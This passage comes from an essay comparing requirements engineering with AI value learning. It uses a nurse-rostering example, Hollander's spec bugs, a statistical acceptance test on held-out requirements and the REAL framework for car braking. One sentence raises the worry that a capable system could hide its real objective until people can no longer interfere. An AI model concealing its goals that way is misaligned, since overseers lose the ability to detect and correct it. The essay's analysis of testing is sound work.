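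The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose the hospital numbers its staff in the order they join, and every experienced nurse in the training data has a number below 4,000. A roster program trained on a correct reward could learn to put someone with a low number on every night shift, and it would still pass a test on held-out months. Then a healthcare assistant with the number 3,100 qualifies as a nurse, and the program puts her on a Saturday night with another new nurse. The reward function would give this roster a very low score, but the trained program no longer uses it. This resembles partial identifiability, except that the developers are now unsure what goal the program has learned, rather than what the charge nurse wanted.

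A defender of the comparison can fairly say that this is not a failure of elicitation. In Easterbrook's terms it is a problem of verification, not validation, and ordinary software has bugs too. But programmers can usually find a bug by reading the code, while developers of a neural network have to rely much more on how it behaves in tests.

Tests may not be enough for some of what people mean by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings: doing tasks reliably, not making harmful social trends worse, and not steering the world towards outcomes that people don't want. An analyst can write requirements and tests for the first two. The third includes the worry that a very capable system would hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere. Such a system would also pass the tests, so the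 analogy with a stakeholder reviewing a trial roster is little help.

### Spec bugs

When an analyst shows the charge nurse a trial roster, the nurse can object to something nobody had written down. Developers usually test value learning by checking whether the model predicts choices they held back from training, which gives the nurse no such chance. Those choices also come from the same kinds of situation as the training data, as the staff numbers showed.

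Hollander, who founded a company that tests self-driving vehicles, is most concerned with what he calls spec bugs, which are gaps between the requirements people wrote and what they wanted. In his main example, a delivery robot stopped and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing. He says such bugs seem obvious once found, but nobody can list them all in advance.

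They may be more common in systems that learn. Hollander describes how developers of self-driving cars often start with almost no specification beyond imitating good human drivers and driving more safely than they do. The developers then add situations and checks, which gradually become the specification. This is value learning followed by elicitation, with failures taking the place of interviews.

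His method is to run huge numbers of simulations that combine many kinds of risk, such as bad weather, aggressive drivers, a punctured tyre and another country's traffic rules. A robotaxi once hit a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road, and testers are more likely to find that combination if they mix conditions at random. They look for near misses as well as crashes, and check what happens at the edge of the conditions a system was built for, such as when snow starts to fall on a car that should never drive in snow. They also generalise from each bug. The stationary robot, for example, might lead them to ask what a parked self-driving car should do if a tsunami is coming.

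On the ward, testers could combine a flu outbreak, a bank holiday, an intake of new nurses and an error in the seniority records. Random combinations would soon leave two newly qualified nurses alone at night. But the simulation would flag this only if somebody had written a check for it, and nobody has because the night rule is missing. Either a person has to look at the rosters or the checks have to cover something related, such as total experience on each shift. Similarly, a simulated street without wheelchair users would never have revealed the problem with the delivery robot. Hollander's case rests on examples and professional experience, and his company sells this kind of testing.

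### Testing on requirements the system has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a mathematical version of this idea. They propose holding back whole requirements from training, as well as individual examples.

Each requirement has three parts: a loss that measures how badly the system does, a range of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold for the average loss. For the night rule, the loss might be 1 for a night without an experienced nurse and 0 otherwise, the situations could be months with several nurses off sick, and the threshold could be 0.02. The threshold prevents the system from trading one requirement against another. Once a car drives well enough on empty roads, driving even better there can't compensate for hitting pedestrians.

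The most practical result is a rule for accepting a finished system. The developers draw n new requirements at random and test each one in k new situations, where:

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

k = ln 2 / (2γ²)

They round both numbers up and accept the system only if it passes every test. If the system exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of all requirements, they accept it with probability at most δ.

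Suppose ε and γ are both 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The developers need 60 new requirements and 35 situations for each, or 2,100 tests. In a bad system, more than 10% of the requirements have a serious violation, and 35 situations are enough to expose such a violation at least half the time. Each new requirement therefore has at least about a 5% chance of exposing a violation, and the chance that none of the 60 does is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

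This works for any system, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. If the pool contains requirements for wards that number their staff differently, the roster program that learned to look for low staff numbers will probably fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a system's violations on its training requirements and on all requirements. Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as many new requirements and situations, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

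The guarantees assume that the developers draw requirements independently from a fixed pool and finish the system before they test it. If they repair the system after a failure, they need a fresh set of requirements for the next test. The 5% limits how often a bad system passes, which doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good. A good system can also fail through bad luck.

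The 10% allowance would worry an analyst, because the violations it tolerates could include the night rule. A hospital would have to test that rule every time instead of waiting for it to come up in a random draw. The bigger difficulty is where the pool comes from. If it contains only requirements that the manager mentioned, the night rule isn't in it and can never be drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that building a pool that represents people's intentions remains an open problem. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but it might miss the same requirements as the system under test. They also leave open how many training requirements a system needs before it will satisfy new ones.

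They do give a method for meeting the training requirements. It trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to the requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of the models at random for each task. They prove that this satisfies every training requirement on average over the random choice, provided that training works well for any weighting and that a single system could satisfy nearly all the requirements by a margin. The second condition fails when stakeholders want incompatible things, as the senior and newer nurses did over Christmas.

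### Deciding what a failure means

A failed test doesn't show what to change. The specification may be wrong, the system may not have learned it, the world may differ from the developers' assumptions, or the requirement may be too demanding. *From Failure to Alignment* presents REAL, a framework that uses Zave and Jackson's relation to distinguish these possibilities. Its developers, who include Nuseibeh, expect learned systems to fail and treat each failure as evidence about the domain assumptions, the specification or the requirements.

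REAL works in a loop. Engineers first search for situations in which the system breaks a requirement, and discard those outside the conditions the system was designed for. They then group the failures and identify the obstacle behind each group. They change the data, the model, the surrounding system, the requirements or the stated assumptions, and test again.

They tried it on a simulated car that has to brake for pedestrians. A learned model detected people in the camera image, and ordinary code applied the brakes. The search found that the car consistently failed to brake for children, and that fog and clothing with unusual brightness or contrast also caused problems. The team then tried several repairs:

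| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detection model | 17% more accurate but 28% slower, so it still braked too late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 more images of children | Collisions in scenes that had failed before fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Training on 50 examples of failures | Little improvement |
| Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs |

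The rewritten requirements also specify how well the car must see and how quickly it must react. In the first repair, a detector with a better accuracy score still left the car unsafe. A developer who looked only at that score would have underestimated the problem.

The experiment doesn't isolate the REAL framework's effect, as *From Failure to Alignment* says. A team that noticed the missed children without REAL could have trained on the same images. Some tests were also very small, with five runs per type of pedestrian in the original fog experiment, and the simulator is much simpler than a real street.

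In one of REAL's repairs, engineers revise the assumptions, for example by stating that the car operates only in clear weather. This makes the argument valid again, but it doesn't protect the child unless something keeps the car off the road in fog. Somebody has to make the new assumption true, as in the ward example, where K2 assumed that nurses work their rostered shifts.

### The record of requirements practice

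These objections can make requirements engineering look more reliable than it is. Van Lamsweerde wrote in 2008 that people had long recognised errors in requirements as the most frequent, persistent, expensive and dangerous kind of software error. He also called them the major cause of late delivery, cost overruns and systems that disappoint their users. He was arguing for a more disciplined approach, so he had reason to stress the problem, but the evidence on interviews doesn't suggest that analysts have solved it. In the experiments by Aranda and colleagues, analysts missed most of what even fully open clients could have told them.

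Hollander's examples come mostly from established branches of engineering. The planners of the bridge to Malmö misjudged the capacity it would need because they didn't foresee how the bridge would change people's travel habits. Processor designers often verify security mathematically, yet the Spectre and Meltdown flaws stayed hidden for about 20 years. Soldiers called in a fatal air strike on their own position because their targeting device was programmed to reset its coordinates after a battery change.

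None of these failures involved a learned reward, and the designers could have asked the future users. The fair comparison for value learning is therefore with what analysts achieve on real projects. An analyst who had watched a soldier change the battery might have caught the last fault, but only if she had thought to check the coordinates afterwards.
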